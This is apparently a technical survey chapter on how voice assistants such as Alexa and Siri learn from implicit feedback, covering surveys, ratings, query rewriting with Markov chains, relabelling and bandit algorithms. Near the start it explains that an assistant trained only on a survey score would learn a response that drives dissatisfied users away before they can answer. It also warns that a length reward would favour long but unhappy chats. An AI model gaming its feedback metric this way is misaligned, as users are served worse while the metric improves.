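| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
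| Satisfied | 700 | 600 |
| Dissatisfied but listen to the end | 300 | 100 |
| Dissatisfied and interrupt | 0 | 300 |
| Users Alexa can ask | 1,000 | 700 |
| Survey score | 70% | 86% |
| True satisfaction | 70% | 60% |

Answer B scores 16 points higher in the survey because it drives away most of the users who dislike it before they can respond. An assistant trained only on the survey score would learn to give answer B.

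Amazon's system avoids the worst of this by using the annotation-trained model for interrupted turns. As a result, it relies on annotators, who have difficulty guessing what users wanted, for the turns where users are most likely to be unhappy.

Researchers can correct for some kinds of missing answers by weighting the replies they receive. If one group of users replies half as often as the rest, each of its replies can count twice. *USM* (2024) describes two models for surveys in a recommendation feed. The first predicts who will submit a survey, and its predictions are used to correct the training of the second, which predicts the answers. On the satisfaction survey, this improved predictions most clearly where a reply was unlikely. In the quarter of cases least likely to get a reply, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

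Weighting wouldn't fix answer B, though, because it needs at least a few replies from each group to scale up, and Alexa has none from people who interrupt.

A better solution might be to ask later. Si, Denney and Li (2019), in *Quality survey integrated into a virtual assistant*, propose sending a notification after requests with no clear end, such as "play jazz music". It would show the original request to remind the user what happened. They don't suggest it for interruptions, but it could reach those users too. Their design limits how often each person is surveyed, for example to once every thirty days, and asks more often about rarely used features so that responses about the weather forecast don't make up most of the sample. The answers go to a dashboard that helps developers decide what to fix, and the proposal doesn't mention training a model on them.

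### Ratings in the Alexa Prize

Yes-or-no survey questions suit requests for a weather forecast better than they suit conversations. In the Alexa Prize, an annual competition that Amazon started in 2017, university teams built "socialbots" to chat with Alexa users about films, sport or the news. Alexa connected each user to one of the bots at random. After the conversation, it asked how they felt about speaking with the bot again, on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). To win the grand prize, a bot had to earn an average rating of 4.0 in conversations lasting at least 20 minutes.

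Some teams used the ratings as a reward. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes one model that learned to predict a user's rating and another that learned to choose responses with high predicted ratings. The predictions were more accurate than always guessing the average rating, but their rank correlation with real ratings was only 0.19. The team suggests this may be because one misunderstanding at the end can ruin the score of an otherwise excellent chat, several people may be talking to the device at once, and users start with different expectations.

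Other teams simplified the ratings into two classes. *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features* (2023) used data from a sister competition for bots that help with tasks, and counted ratings of 4 and 5 as good and all other ratings as bad. This threshold made 45% of the conversations in the training data bad, but only 31% would have been bad if a 3 had counted as good, as it did in the Cortana study by Sarikaya and colleagues.

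Ratings remain noisy even on a simpler scale. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examined 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the socialbot that won the Alexa Prize in 2018. Users gave 44% of them a 5. An expert reviewed 50 of these and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. In one conversation that the user rated 5, the bot failed to recognise Harry Potter, then misheard the user again, and the user said they had to go.

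Liang and colleagues also had two experts compare about 400 pairs of conversations and choose the one in each pair that would make a user more likely to return. The experts disagreed with the users' ratings on about a third of the pairs. They disagreed on 45% of pairs when the ratings were one point apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and on 16% when one user had given a 5 and the other a 1.

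The researchers therefore trained a model to compare conversations rather than to predict a rating. It gives each conversation a score, o, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(o_A − o_B))

Training has three stages. The model first learns to tell real conversations from ones in which the researchers have replaced a sentence with a random one. The researchers then replace each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations, which evens out quirks in individual ratings. Finally, they estimate how much each original rating helps to predict the experts' choices on 200 pairs, delete the ratings that make the predictions worse, and retrain the model on the rest.

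The finished model agreed with the experts on 89.2% of the 203 test pairs, compared with 73% for a model trained to compare raw ratings. This is a large improvement, but the test measures only agreement with experts. The cleaning also treats a user's rating as noise when it doesn't help predict what the experts chose. Some of the deleted ratings were surely careless, but others may have come from people who enjoyed a conversation that an expert found dull, and the method can't distinguish the two.

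The resulting labels are also not quite preference labels in the usual sense, because each pair joins two conversations with different people and no user chose between them.

### Should a longer conversation count as a better one?

The Alexa Prize rewards both high ratings and long conversations, but the two are only weakly correlated. In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.134 across about 32,000 rated conversations with the socialbot Athena, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.095 for a different bot in 2018.

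Walker, Harmon and colleagues argue that conversation length is a better training signal than ratings. Only about 20% of users leave a rating, whereas every conversation has a length. Users are also free to stop at any time, so a long chat suggests that they are interested. Length correlated more strongly with users' compliments (0.216) than ratings did (0.068). It was also far easier to predict. The team's best model of ratings explained 13.5% of their variation, while a model using features that would work for any socialbot explained 86% of the variation in length.

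The point about compliments is good evidence, though the correlation is weak. The point about prediction is much less convincing, since a measure can be easy to predict and still be the wrong one to aim for. Training a bot on length would reward conversations like one in the paper, where a student talked to Athena for 41 exchanges, well above the average of about 24, while repeatedly saying "I don't care", and rated the conversation 1.

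Users often start a socialbot by accident, as *Athena 2.0* (2021) notes, and this distorts both measures. About 5,000 of the rated conversations consisted only of Athena's greeting, and all of them got a 1. Walker, Harmon and colleagues excluded conversations with fewer than five exchanges when they trained their models, because these were too short for anyone to judge the bot fairly.

The Athena team scored topics on both ratings and conversation length, and used the scores to decide what Athena should bring up. *Athena 2.0* reports that both measures rose significantly. Combining them seems safer than relying on either one, at least for small talk. It would make little sense for setting an alarm, where PARADISE would count every extra exchange against the assistant.

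### What Google has published

Google has run satisfaction surveys inside its products since 2006. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014), short for "Happiness Tracking Surveys", describes how the company invites a random sample of users each week and then doesn't invite them again for at least 12 weeks. In the main question, users rate how satisfied or dissatisfied they are with the product overall on a seven-point scale. Teams use the answers to track satisfaction over time and to compare old and new versions in A/B tests, which assign each user to one of the two at random.

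Müller and Sedley acknowledge that frequent users see more survey invitations, so the results probably over-represent them. They argue that this matters less when comparing two versions of a product, because the bias affects both equally. That holds as long as the new version doesn't change who answers. In the example with answers A and B, it did, and the comparison led to the wrong choice.

At least one Google product team has used these surveys to improve its models. The team linked survey answers to records of what the same people had done, and found that satisfaction didn't always match the usual behavioural signals. It used that finding to refine the models that classify behaviour as good or bad. Müller and Sedley don't name the product.

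Google's clearest case of training on survey answers is YouTube, which asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five count towards "valued watchtime". YouTube trained a model on the answers to predict what other viewers would have said, and holds some answers back to check the predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method for short videos, in which survey answers are reduced to two classes. Both companies use this approach because, like Amazon, they have few answers and a huge number of users.

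There appears to be no published evidence that Google trained Google Assistant on satisfaction surveys. Google says that human reviewers read and annotate the text of requests to improve the assistant, and that users can send a complaint by saying "Hey Google, send feedback". 9to5Google's *Google surveying Android users about Assistant Driving Mode* reported that Google also emailed some people a three-minute survey about Assistant's driving mode. Google told them that their answers would help it create "the best experience for users", which could mean retraining a model or only changing the app's design.

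## How do rephrased requests teach an assistant to correct its errors?

When a user rephrases a request and then gets what they wanted, the session contains a wording that failed and one that worked, such as "Play Fearless" and "Play Fearless by Taylor Swift" in the "Fearless" session. Amazon used such pairs in two ways. With query rewriting, Alexa could replace the failed wording with the successful one before the request reached language understanding. Engineers could also use the pair to retrain the model that had made the mistake. Rewriting is quicker to launch and to undo, because the models stay as they are and engineers can delete a bad rewrite within hours. Retraining is slower, but it can also help with similar requests that nobody has rephrased yet.

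### Turning sessions into paths

Ponnusamy and colleagues built Alexa's rewriting system from three months of logs covering millions of customers. They started a new session whenever more than 45 seconds passed between requests. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it (the domain, the intent and any named items), so different wordings of the same request counted as one. Without this step, most wordings would be too rare to show a pattern.

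Each session then becomes a path from one interpretation to the next, ending in success or failure. It ends in failure if the user's last words were something like "stop" or "cancel", or if they left after Alexa said it couldn't find what they had asked for. Every other session counts as a success, even if Alexa played the wrong song and the user stopped it after a minute, because that "stop" falls in the next session.

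The paper illustrates the method with three sessions in which Alexa mishears the album title "Despicable Me":

1. "Play stickable me", then "Can you play stickable me", then the user gives up.
2. "Put on stickable me", then "Play songs from stickable me", then "Play Despicable Me", which works.
3. "Play stickable me", then "Play the album stickable me", then "Play Despicable Me", which works.

Alexa interprets these requests in four ways: A (a song named "stickable me"), B (songs from "stickable me"), C (an album named "stickable me") and D (the album "Despicable Me"). The three paths are A → A → failure, A → B → D → success, and A → C → D → success.

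The probability of moving from one interpretation to another is the share of times that the second came straight after the first:

P(j | i) = (times j comes straight after i) / (times i occurs)

A occurs four times, and is followed once each by A, B, C and failure, so each of these has a probability of 1/4.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
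| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is an absorbing Markov chain. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current interpretation, not on how the user got there. "Absorbing" means that every path eventually ends in success or failure.

### Choosing a rewrite

The four columns from "To A" to "To D" form a matrix, Q, which holds the probabilities of moving between interpretations in one step. Multiplying Q by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, Q³ gives them for three, and so on. Adding up all of these, together with the identity matrix I for zero steps, gives what mathematicians call the fundamental matrix:

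N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

The entry N(s, t) is the average number of times a user who starts at interpretation s passes through interpretation t. In the example, nobody passes through D more than once, so N(A, D) is the probability of getting from A to D.

The shortest routes take two steps. A → B → D has a probability of 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, and so does A → C → D, which makes 1/2. A user may also repeat the failed request before trying B or C. One repeat adds 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, two repeats add 1/32, and so on:

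N(A, D) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = (1/2) / (1 − 1/4) = 2/3

To score a possible rewrite from s to t, the system multiplies this by the chance that t leads straight to success:

Score(s → t) = N(s, t) × P(success | t)

D always succeeds, so rewriting A as D scores 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. A, B and C never lead directly to success, so they score 0. The system picks the interpretation with the highest score, and if that is the original one, it leaves the request unchanged. In this example, it rewrites "stickable me" as "Despicable Me".

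In the example, 2/3 of users would have reached the album on their own. Ponnusamy and colleagues, in a 2021 extension of the paper, describe this rewrite as raising the likelihood of success from 0 to 2/3, but a user whom Alexa sends straight to D succeeds every time. The third who would have given up gain the most, provided they wanted the same album.

The last step turns the interpretation back into words. Alexa may interpret the same words differently at different times, and many wordings can share an interpretation. So the system adds up the scores over all these combinations, weighted by how common each one is, and chooses the wording with the highest total.

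The real chain had about a million interpretations, far too many for Amazon to compute N directly. But about 97% of them had short paths, typically no more than five steps. The engineers therefore followed the paths from each interpretation to a depth of five and solved a small matrix for each one. They stored the results in a table of original requests and their replacements, so Alexa could look up each request when it came in.

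### Good and bad rewrites

| Original request | Rewrite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Play maj and dragons | Play Imagine Dragons | Good |
| Don't ever play that song again | Thumbs down this song | Good |
| Play A.B.C. | Play the alphabet song | Good |
| Turn the volume to half | Volume five | Good |
| Play Island ninety point five | Play Island ninety-eight point five | Good |
| Play swaggy playlist | Shuffle my songs | Bad |
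| Play Carter Five by Lil Wayne | Play Carter Four by Lil Wayne | Bad |

The good rewrites correct several kinds of error. Alexa misheard "Imagine Dragons" and failed to understand "don't ever play that song again", and a user gave it the wrong frequency for the radio station. The method works without identifying which component failed or whether the user made the mistake.

A weakness of the scoring rule is that it measures how many sessions end well at a request, but not whether that request means the same as the original one. Suppose 100 sessions start with a request for a playlist that Alexa can't find. In 30 of them the user eventually gets the playlist, in 35 they settle for "shuffle my songs", and in the rest they give up. The rule will choose "shuffle my songs". The Markov assumption makes this worse, because the success rate for "shuffle my songs" is based on everyone who says it,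 and most of them presumably wanted exactly that.

Users who asked for "Carter Five" probably wanted an album that Alexa couldn't play yet and settled for the previous one. Rewriting the request to ask for the previous album makes some sense until the new album arrives, but then it stops people from hearing the new one.

Amazon therefore ran a separate check that compared the defect rate of each rewrite with that of the original request and removed rewrites that did significantly worse. By 2021 this check ran every four hours, while the table was updated daily. In one example, Alexa rewrote "play Walk Hard by Dewey Cox" as "play Walk Hard". The original had gone wrong 6 times out of 8 and the rewrite 8 times out of 24. Ponnusamy and colleagues call this improvement significant at the 1% level, but their own test gives about a 2% probability of such a result by chance alone, which just misses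 that level. The rewrite stays either way, because the check removes only rewrites that are significantly worse. A bad rewrite of a rare request could therefore survive for a long time.

To speed things up, the researchers added a model that predicts a rewrite's defect rate from other rewrites with similar interpretations. Annotators reviewed 152 of the rewrites it removed and agreed that 113 should have been removed. But the model caught only about 13% of the bad rewrites. Bad rewrites made up about 6.4% of a sample of 921 distinct rewrites.

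Neither check protects people with minority tastes. If a rewrite helps seven listeners and gives three the wrong song, the average defect rate falls and the rewrite stays in the table. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make Alexa worse for users outside the majority.

### How much did rewriting help?

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Annotators judged 5,679 distinct rewrites before launch | 93.4% accurate, 12.0 wins per loss |
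| A/B test against no rewriting, over two weeks | Over 30% fewer defects on rewritten requests |
| Count of distinct rewrites with a significant effect, three months after launch | 11.8 wins per loss |

A "win" is a rewrite that improves the user's experience and a "loss" is one that makes it worse. The ratios of wins to losses before and after launch measure different things, though Ponnusamy and colleagues note how closely they agree. The ratio before launch is based on annotators' judgements. The one after launch counts only rewrites that significantly changed the defect rate according to a model, and Amazon was already using the same kind of test to remove losses. Both ratios count each distinct rewrite once, however many people it affects.

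For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network to produce the second request in a rephrase pair from the first. Its rewrites were correct only 55.2% of the time. However, they tested it on requests that the Markov chain had rewritten, which favours the chain. The network could rewrite any request, including ones that the chain had never seen, but it couldn't identify requests that should be left unchanged.

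In a separate nine-week trial, Alexa gained one extra interaction for every two corrections. Ponnusamy and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, which is plausible, but the count doesn't show what people were asking for.

Later figures from Liu and colleagues cover all of Alexa's rewriting methods together over six weeks. When the system's confidence was high enough to rewrite a request, it did so 98% of the time and left a random 2% unchanged. The unchanged requests show what would have happened without rewriting. Comparing rewritten requests with the rest of Alexa's traffic would make rewriting look useless or even harmful, because the system picks out requests that tend to go wrong. The unchanged requests also let engineers notice when an original request, such as the one for "Carter Five", starts to work.

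Alexa rewrote 5.2% to 5.3% of its traffic in those weeks, and the rewritten requests had about 18% fewer defects than the held-out ones. The reduction grew from 17.7% in the first week to 18.2% in the sixth. That half-point rise, reported without a margin of error, is weak evidence of the steady improvement Liu and colleagues describe. The defect figures also come from Amazon's feedback interpreter, which had scored rewriting slightly higher than annotators did.

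An 18% reduction in defects on 5% of traffic is a modest gain for Alexa as a whole. If the eligible requests had failed as often as all the others, rewriting would have removed about 1% of Alexa's defects. If they had failed five times as often, the figure would still have been just under 4%. That is a lot of requests for a service of Alexa's size, but most defects occurred in requests that rewriting did not cover.

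### Requests that nobody has rephrased

The Markov chain's table works only if a user says exactly the same words as earlier users did. Amazon added a search system to handle requests that are worded differently. *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) describes how this system looks through past requests for a similar one that usually succeeds.

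The search has two stages. Neural networks first turn the request into a list of numbers and quickly find past requests with similar lists. A slower model then ranks these candidates using about 250 more features, such as how much the wording differs and how often each candidate has led to a defect. When Alexa heard "what's the weather forecast for papa Michigan", the first stage scored "what's the weather forecast for Portage Michigan", which has nearly the same wording, above the correct rephrasing, "weather report for Paw Paw Michigan". The second stage reversed that order.

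These models learned from 40 million unannotated pairs of consecutive requests. The first request in each pair had led to a defect, and the second had succeeded within 45 seconds. The two also had to be similar in spelling, or the second had to appear among the transcriptions that speech recognition had considered for the first. These conditions exclude many changes of mind, such as switching from Imagine Dragons to pop music, but they also exclude corrections that use completely different words.

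The system searched two indexes. The global index covered a month of requests from all users. The personal index held only one user's successful requests from the past 30 days, and its suggestions took priority. This helps when the right answer depends on the user. "Turn on cam" makes sense from someone with a smart camera, but it is probably a mishearing if the user owns a device called "Kim". "Turn on the moon light" might refer to a lamp named "the moon" in one home and be a slip for "Moonlight Sonata" in another.

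Using a person's history to rewrite requests can also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, the system changes "What's the temperature in Wilkeson" to a question about Wilkerson because the user had asked about Wilkerson before. If that user later visits Wilkeson, a real town in Washington, they may get the wrong forecast. A personal index also requires Amazon to link a month of requests to a particular user, even though Fan and colleagues describe the data as anonymised.

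In a one-week A/B test with English-speaking users in the United States, adding the global search to the Markov chain reduced the defect rate by 13%. Adding the personal index reduced it by a further 4%, and people rephrased their requests 4.3% less often. These figures presumably apply to the requests that the new systems affected, since the global search increased the number of rewrites by only 13.5%. On about 6,000 test requests that depended on a user's own history, the personal search offered a rewrite 12 times as often as the global search.

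The table and the search can only suggest requests that users have already made. For requests with no good match, Liu and colleagues describe a third method, in which a language model writes a new request. Engineers trained it on successful rephrases, from which it could learn to change "Turn on Moonlight Sonata" to "Play Moonlight Sonata", for example. A second model corrects only names, such as changing "Staring to Sun" to "Staring at the Sun". It can produce only names that exist in a catalogue, though it can still choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues give separate A/B results for the Markov chain and the search but not for generated rewrites, so it is hard to say how much the rewrites added.

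### Correcting a request on the spot

Amazon's methods mostly use one person's correction to help somebody else later, while Apple's engineers worked on using it immediately. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens et al., 2021) gives the example of a user who says "Call Uncle LeVar", which the assistant hears as "Call Uncle of R". The user replies, "No, I said Uncle LeVar". The reply leaves out "call", so the assistant has to combine it with the original request.

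The model represents words by how they sound, so that "of R" lies close to "LeVar". It builds the corrected request one word at a time, taking each word from either the first utterance or the second, and produces "Call Uncle LeVar". A final check accepts the result only if it sounds enough like the original. The researchers trained the model on about 350,000 artificial corrections, which they made by taking real speech recognition errors and adding the kind of reply a user might give.

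It is hard to tell when someone is correcting the assistant. In a test set of about 9,300 follow-up requests, only 4.8% were corrections. The best version of the model reduced word errors in the corrected requests by 25.8%, but it also rewrote 6.8% of the follow-ups that needed no correction. Those roughly 600 unnecessary rewrites outnumbered the 450 real corrections in the test set. A simpler network reduced word errors by 19% with about 190 unnecessary rewrites, which seems a better tradeoff for a product. Neither works if the assistant mishears the name again.

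*MARRS* (2023) later described an Apple rewriter that handles such corrections on the user's device. The rewriter passes on both the original request and the rewrite so that later components can choose between them, whereas Alexa's system replaced the original.

### Retraining language understanding

Rewriting a request works around a model's mistakes without changing the model, but Park and colleagues used rephrases to correct Alexa's language understanding itself. They started with automatic tools that flag defects and detect rephrases, then trained two more models to turn the tools' output into labels.

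The first model picks out the defects that are worth fixing. Most defects have nothing to do with language understanding, so relabelling all of them would do more harm than good. The model was trained to predict defects using only the information available to language understanding when the request came in. If that information is enough to predict that a request will go wrong, language understanding should be able to learn to treat the request differently. If a request fails because a music service is down, that information can't predict the failure, and the model should leave the defect out.

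Annotators checked 100 defects in each of ten domains before and after this filtering:

| Cause of the defect | All defects | Defects the model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 29.8% | 29.1% |
| Language understanding | 14.3% | 39.0% |
| Bad response to a correct interpretation | 24.8% | 11.3% |
| Other or unclear | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The filter nearly tripled the share of selected defects that were language understanding errors, but about three in five still had another or an unclear cause. It did not help remove speech recognition errors, perhaps because a misheard request often looks odd as text, which makes it easy to recognise as a problem.

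The second model assigns the corrected meaning. It relies on the assumption that if a user rephrases a failed request and the new version works, its meaning is also right for the old one. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather at Mission Beach and hears that there are no missions near Long Beach. The user then asks about the weather in San Diego and gets a forecast. Mission Beach is in San Diego, so the second request's meaning also fits the first. If the user had given up and asked about a different city, the model would have given the first request the wrong label.

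Systems for video search still learn from such pairs in 2026, but they check more carefully whether the user had started looking for something else. *WeFair* (2026) collects cases where someone clicked on nothing after one search, then watched a video for more than ten seconds after the next. A large language model then checks whether both searches had the same aim. *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting* (2026) keeps a pair only if words that the user added also appear in their history, such as the titles of videos they have watched. This should remove many unrelated searches, but it also excludes corrections whose added words are not in the user's history.

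Park and colleagues trained their second model on over 8 million pairs of a failed request and a successful rephrase. For each pair, they treated the meaning that had worked as the right answer for the original request and other candidate meanings as wrong ones. The model could then choose the best candidate for any selected defect, including those that nobody had rephrased. Annotators compared 1,000 of the new labels with the original interpretations. They judged the new label better in 399 cases, worse in 77 and neither better nor worse in 365, and couldn't decide on the other 159.

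The researchers used over 300,000 of these labels to train a model that reorders Alexa's list of possible interpretations. The new labels made up only about 3% of its training data. The rest taught it to keep Alexa's existing choices, because the team wanted small improvements without sudden changes. As a result, it agreed with the old system on more than 99% of requests. Annotators then examined 2,000 requests on which the two disagreed, with 200 from each domain:

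| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| New interpretation better | 367 |
| New interpretation worse | 196 |
| Neither better | 1,412 |
| Annotators couldn't decide | 25 |

This gain is real but small. There were fewer than two wins for every loss, compared with 12 for the Markov chain's rewrites, and 71% of the changes made the interpretation neither better nor worse. Wins exceeded losses by 8.5% of the changed requests. Fewer than 1% of requests changed, so the net gain would be less than one request in a thousand if the sample reflected Alexa's traffic, which it did only roughly. The gain was larger for general knowledge questions, with 77 wins and 25 losses, than for shopping, where the margin of 9 wins to 7 losses could easily be due to chance.

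Some of the losses came from the new model following the majority. One user who was trying out free content of a particular type asked for "Wings of Fire". The new model switched to another type of media, probably because more people ask for the title in that form. Park and colleagues suggest that Alexa should ask a question when a request is truly ambiguous.

The A/B test produced a much more favourable result than the annotators' judgements. It covered about 20 intents and over 100 million requests, and on requests where the systems disagreed, the defect rate fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. The test may have used intents on which the method works well. It also measured how users reacted, while the annotators judged whether the interpretation was right. But the tool that counted the defects had also helped to select the training labels, which may have biased the test in the new model's favour.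 The annotators' result is probably more trustworthy.

### Siri's labels from listening behaviour

People sometimes correct an assistant by hand instead of by speaking. They may stop the wrong song and find the right one themselves, which also shows what they meant. *Leveraging User Engagement Signals For Entity Labeling in a Virtual Assistant* (Muralidharan, Kao and colleagues, 2019) uses such behaviour to label the names in Siri's music requests.

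The request "Play play that song Train" shows why these labels are hard to get. "Play That Song" is a song by the band Train, but an annotator who doesn't know it might take "Train" for the title. Apple therefore asked annotators only to mark which words referred to music, and used listeners' behaviour to label the title and artist. If the user listened for more than 30 seconds, the system looked up the song's title and artist and matched them to the words of the request. If the user stopped the song and found another one, the system used the second song's title and artist instead. The matching tolerated small errors, such as "your beautiful" for "You're Beautiful".

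The researchers combined 260,000 or 520,000 of these automatic labels with different numbers of hand-labelled requests. With only 5,000 hand-labelled requests, adding 260,000 automatic labels reduced the error rate for marking musical names from 10.7% to 9.6%. Doubling the hand-labelled data instead reduced it to 9.9%. With 120,000 hand-labelled requests, the automatic labels reduced the error rate only from 7.6% to 7.5%. Automatic labels are therefore most useful for a new feature that has few annotations, although such a feature also has few users to learn from. Increasing the automatic labels to 520,000 didn't improve results on this task, but it helped Siri distinguish titles from artists.

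To find out whether users would notice the difference, Apple ran about 5,000 requests through the old and new systems and had annotators grade the responses. The new system gave 24.6% fewer unsatisfactory responses. Some of this improvement came from the new system checking its answers against a database of songs and artists, rather than from listening behaviour. That check alone roughly halved the errors in requests where it applied. It helps most when a request mentions more than one name, as all the test requests did.

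"Play one by Metallica" could mean any Metallica song or the song "One". Most people who say it then listen to "One", so the model learns to play that. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that this overrides the wishes of someone who would have been happy with any song. That person may well let "One" play for 30 seconds, which would give the system another label in favour of the majority's choice.

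### Teaching speech recognition with later requests

A rephrase can also help correct the transcript of the previous request. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user says "Play It Will Rain" quickly and Alexa transcribes this as "play evil rain". The user then repeats the title more clearly. The two requests sound alike, which suggests that the first transcript was wrong, and the second transcript supplies the right words.

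Tulsiani, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems*, built this idea into Amazon's speech recognition. Users repeated or rephrased a request in about 15% of the interactions the researchers analysed. Two existing speech recognition models had word error rates 11% and 15% higher on requests that users went on to repeat or rephrase than on a random sample. This links rephrasing to recognition errors, but it doesn't show that those errors caused most of the rephrases.

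A speech recognition model in use has to transcribe a request before the user says anything more. The researchers therefore trained two models. The "teacher" works on recordings of past conversations and receives the audio and text from before and after each request. The "student" receives only the current request, as it would on a real device. The teacher transcribes a large number of old requests, and the student learns from these transcripts. People still had to transcribe one request in each of the 10 million conversations used to train the teacher, but the 25,000 hours of audio used to train the student needed no human transcripts.

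On requests that had led to a rephrase, the best teacher model made 9.6% fewer word errors than a model without the surrounding conversation. Later requests helped more than earlier ones, as one would expect if users are correcting the assistant. In a simpler version of the teacher, adding only the later requests reduced errors by 7.4%, compared with 5.1% for adding only the earlier ones.

The student improved much less than the teacher. Its word errors fell by at most 3.1% on requests that had led to a rephrase and 1.8% across the whole test set, which contained only conversations with rephrases. The paper's introduction puts the student's improvement at close to 4%, but its detailed results don't support that. Only the student's figures matter to users, because the teacher can't run on a live request.

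The teacher's results also varied by topic. It made 83% fewer word errors on shopping requests and 37% fewer on music requests, where names are often unusual and the conversation helps to identify them. It made 23% more errors on home automation, and Tulsiani and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the surrounding conversation when commands were already clear. For example, if someone turns on the kitchen light and then asks for the bedroom light, the first request is a poor guide to the words in the second.

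## How does an assistant test new behaviour and learn from the reactions?

An assistant's logs record how people reacted to the response they got, but not how they would have reacted to a different one. If Alexa has always treated "Let's Rock" by the Black Keys as a song, its logs can't show whether people would have preferred the album of that name. *Personalizing Natural Language Understanding using Multi-armed Bandits and Implicit Feedback* (Moerchen, Ernst and Zappella, 2020) describes this problem at Amazon Music. The language understanding system produced several interpretations of each request, but the logs covered only the top-ranked one, so a model trained on them would have learned to favour that one too. The assistant has to try another interpretation on real users to find out whether it works better.

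Each trial risks giving somebody a worse response. Statisticians call the question of how much to experiment the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts.

### Thompson sampling

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. An algorithm that always picks the option with the best average so far will stay with the first, although there is very little evidence about the third after five tries. Experimenting at random would waste half of the experiments on the second option, which is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. In this example,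 it picks the first option 82% of the time, the second almost never and the third 18% of the time.

For each option, the method keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. Its two parameters, α and β, usually both start at 1, which makes all success rates equally plausible. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The average is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows as results come in. To choose, the algorithm draws a random number from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes picks it.

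Liu and colleagues describe how Alexa applies this to query rewriting. The options are to use the original request, use one of the proposed rewrites, or ask the user a question. The algorithm learns from the feedback interpreter, which classifies each turn as a defect or not. That classification depends on what the user does next, so the algorithm updates the options chosen in the previous two turns, not the current one.

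Suppose that Alexa has three options for "Play Fearless": leave it alone, rewrite it as "Play Fearless by Taylor Swift", or ask "Did you mean Fearless by Taylor Swift?" With invented draws and reactions, the first four requests might go like this:

| Request | Draws (original, rewrite, question) | Choice | Verdict | Updated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.48 | Original | Defect | Original: Beta(1, 2), average 0.33 |
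| 2 | 0.21, 0.74, 0.55 | Rewrite | No defect | Rewrite: Beta(2, 1), average 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.58, 0.81 | Question | No defect | Question: Beta(2, 1), average 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.24, 0.69, 0.40 | Rewrite | No defect | Rewrite: Beta(3, 1), average 0.75 |

On the fifth request, Alexa would choose the rewrite with a probability of 57%, the question with 38% and the original with 5%. This example counts each verdict once. Taken literally, the published algorithm counts each verdict twice, because every turn is first one step back and later two steps back.

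Liu and colleagues say the bandit guards against rewrites that go out of date. If another artist releases a hit called "Fearless", updating the rewriting models might take hours or days, while the bandit can start to move away from the old rewrite after the first few complaints. But the published version gives old results as much weight as new ones, so a rewrite with 90 successes and 10 failures would need another 80 failures in a row before its average fell to 0.5. Those failures might take minutes to accumulate for a hit song and years for an obscure one. *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022) proves that the method still works when results arrive late, but the proof assumes that success rates stay fixed, and a new hit would change them. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the bandit contributed by itself.

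Amazon Music did test its bandit separately. The bandit learned how much weight to give to features such as the song's popularity and the listener's liking for the artist, rather than keeping a distribution for each option, so what it learned from one request could carry over to others. A choice counted as a success if music played for a set number of seconds. In A/B tests, the share of successful requests rose by 0.37 percentage points in the United States, 0.41 in the United Kingdom and between 0.15 and 0.93 in five other countries. These gains are averaged over all requests, but the bandit intervened only when the usual interpretation rarely led to music. A simulation before launch estimated that this would happen in 3.8% of requests. If that estimate held, the American gain was about ten percentage points on the requests the bandit changed.

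The bandit also made some odd choices, such as treating "Burn the whole house down" as a request to play "Burn" on a device called "whole house". Engineers' tests of unreleased features skewed its learning, because every test ended in failure. Moerchen and colleagues had to exclude new features until real users had tried them.

### Choosing a skill from old logs

Alexa also has to choose which skill handles a request. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for this, called a policy, that gives each available skill a probability. The researchers train it in batches on the logged results of the previous policy, a method called off-policy learning.

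The difficulty is that the old policy decided which skills got tried. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by giving more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often:

Estimated reward = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

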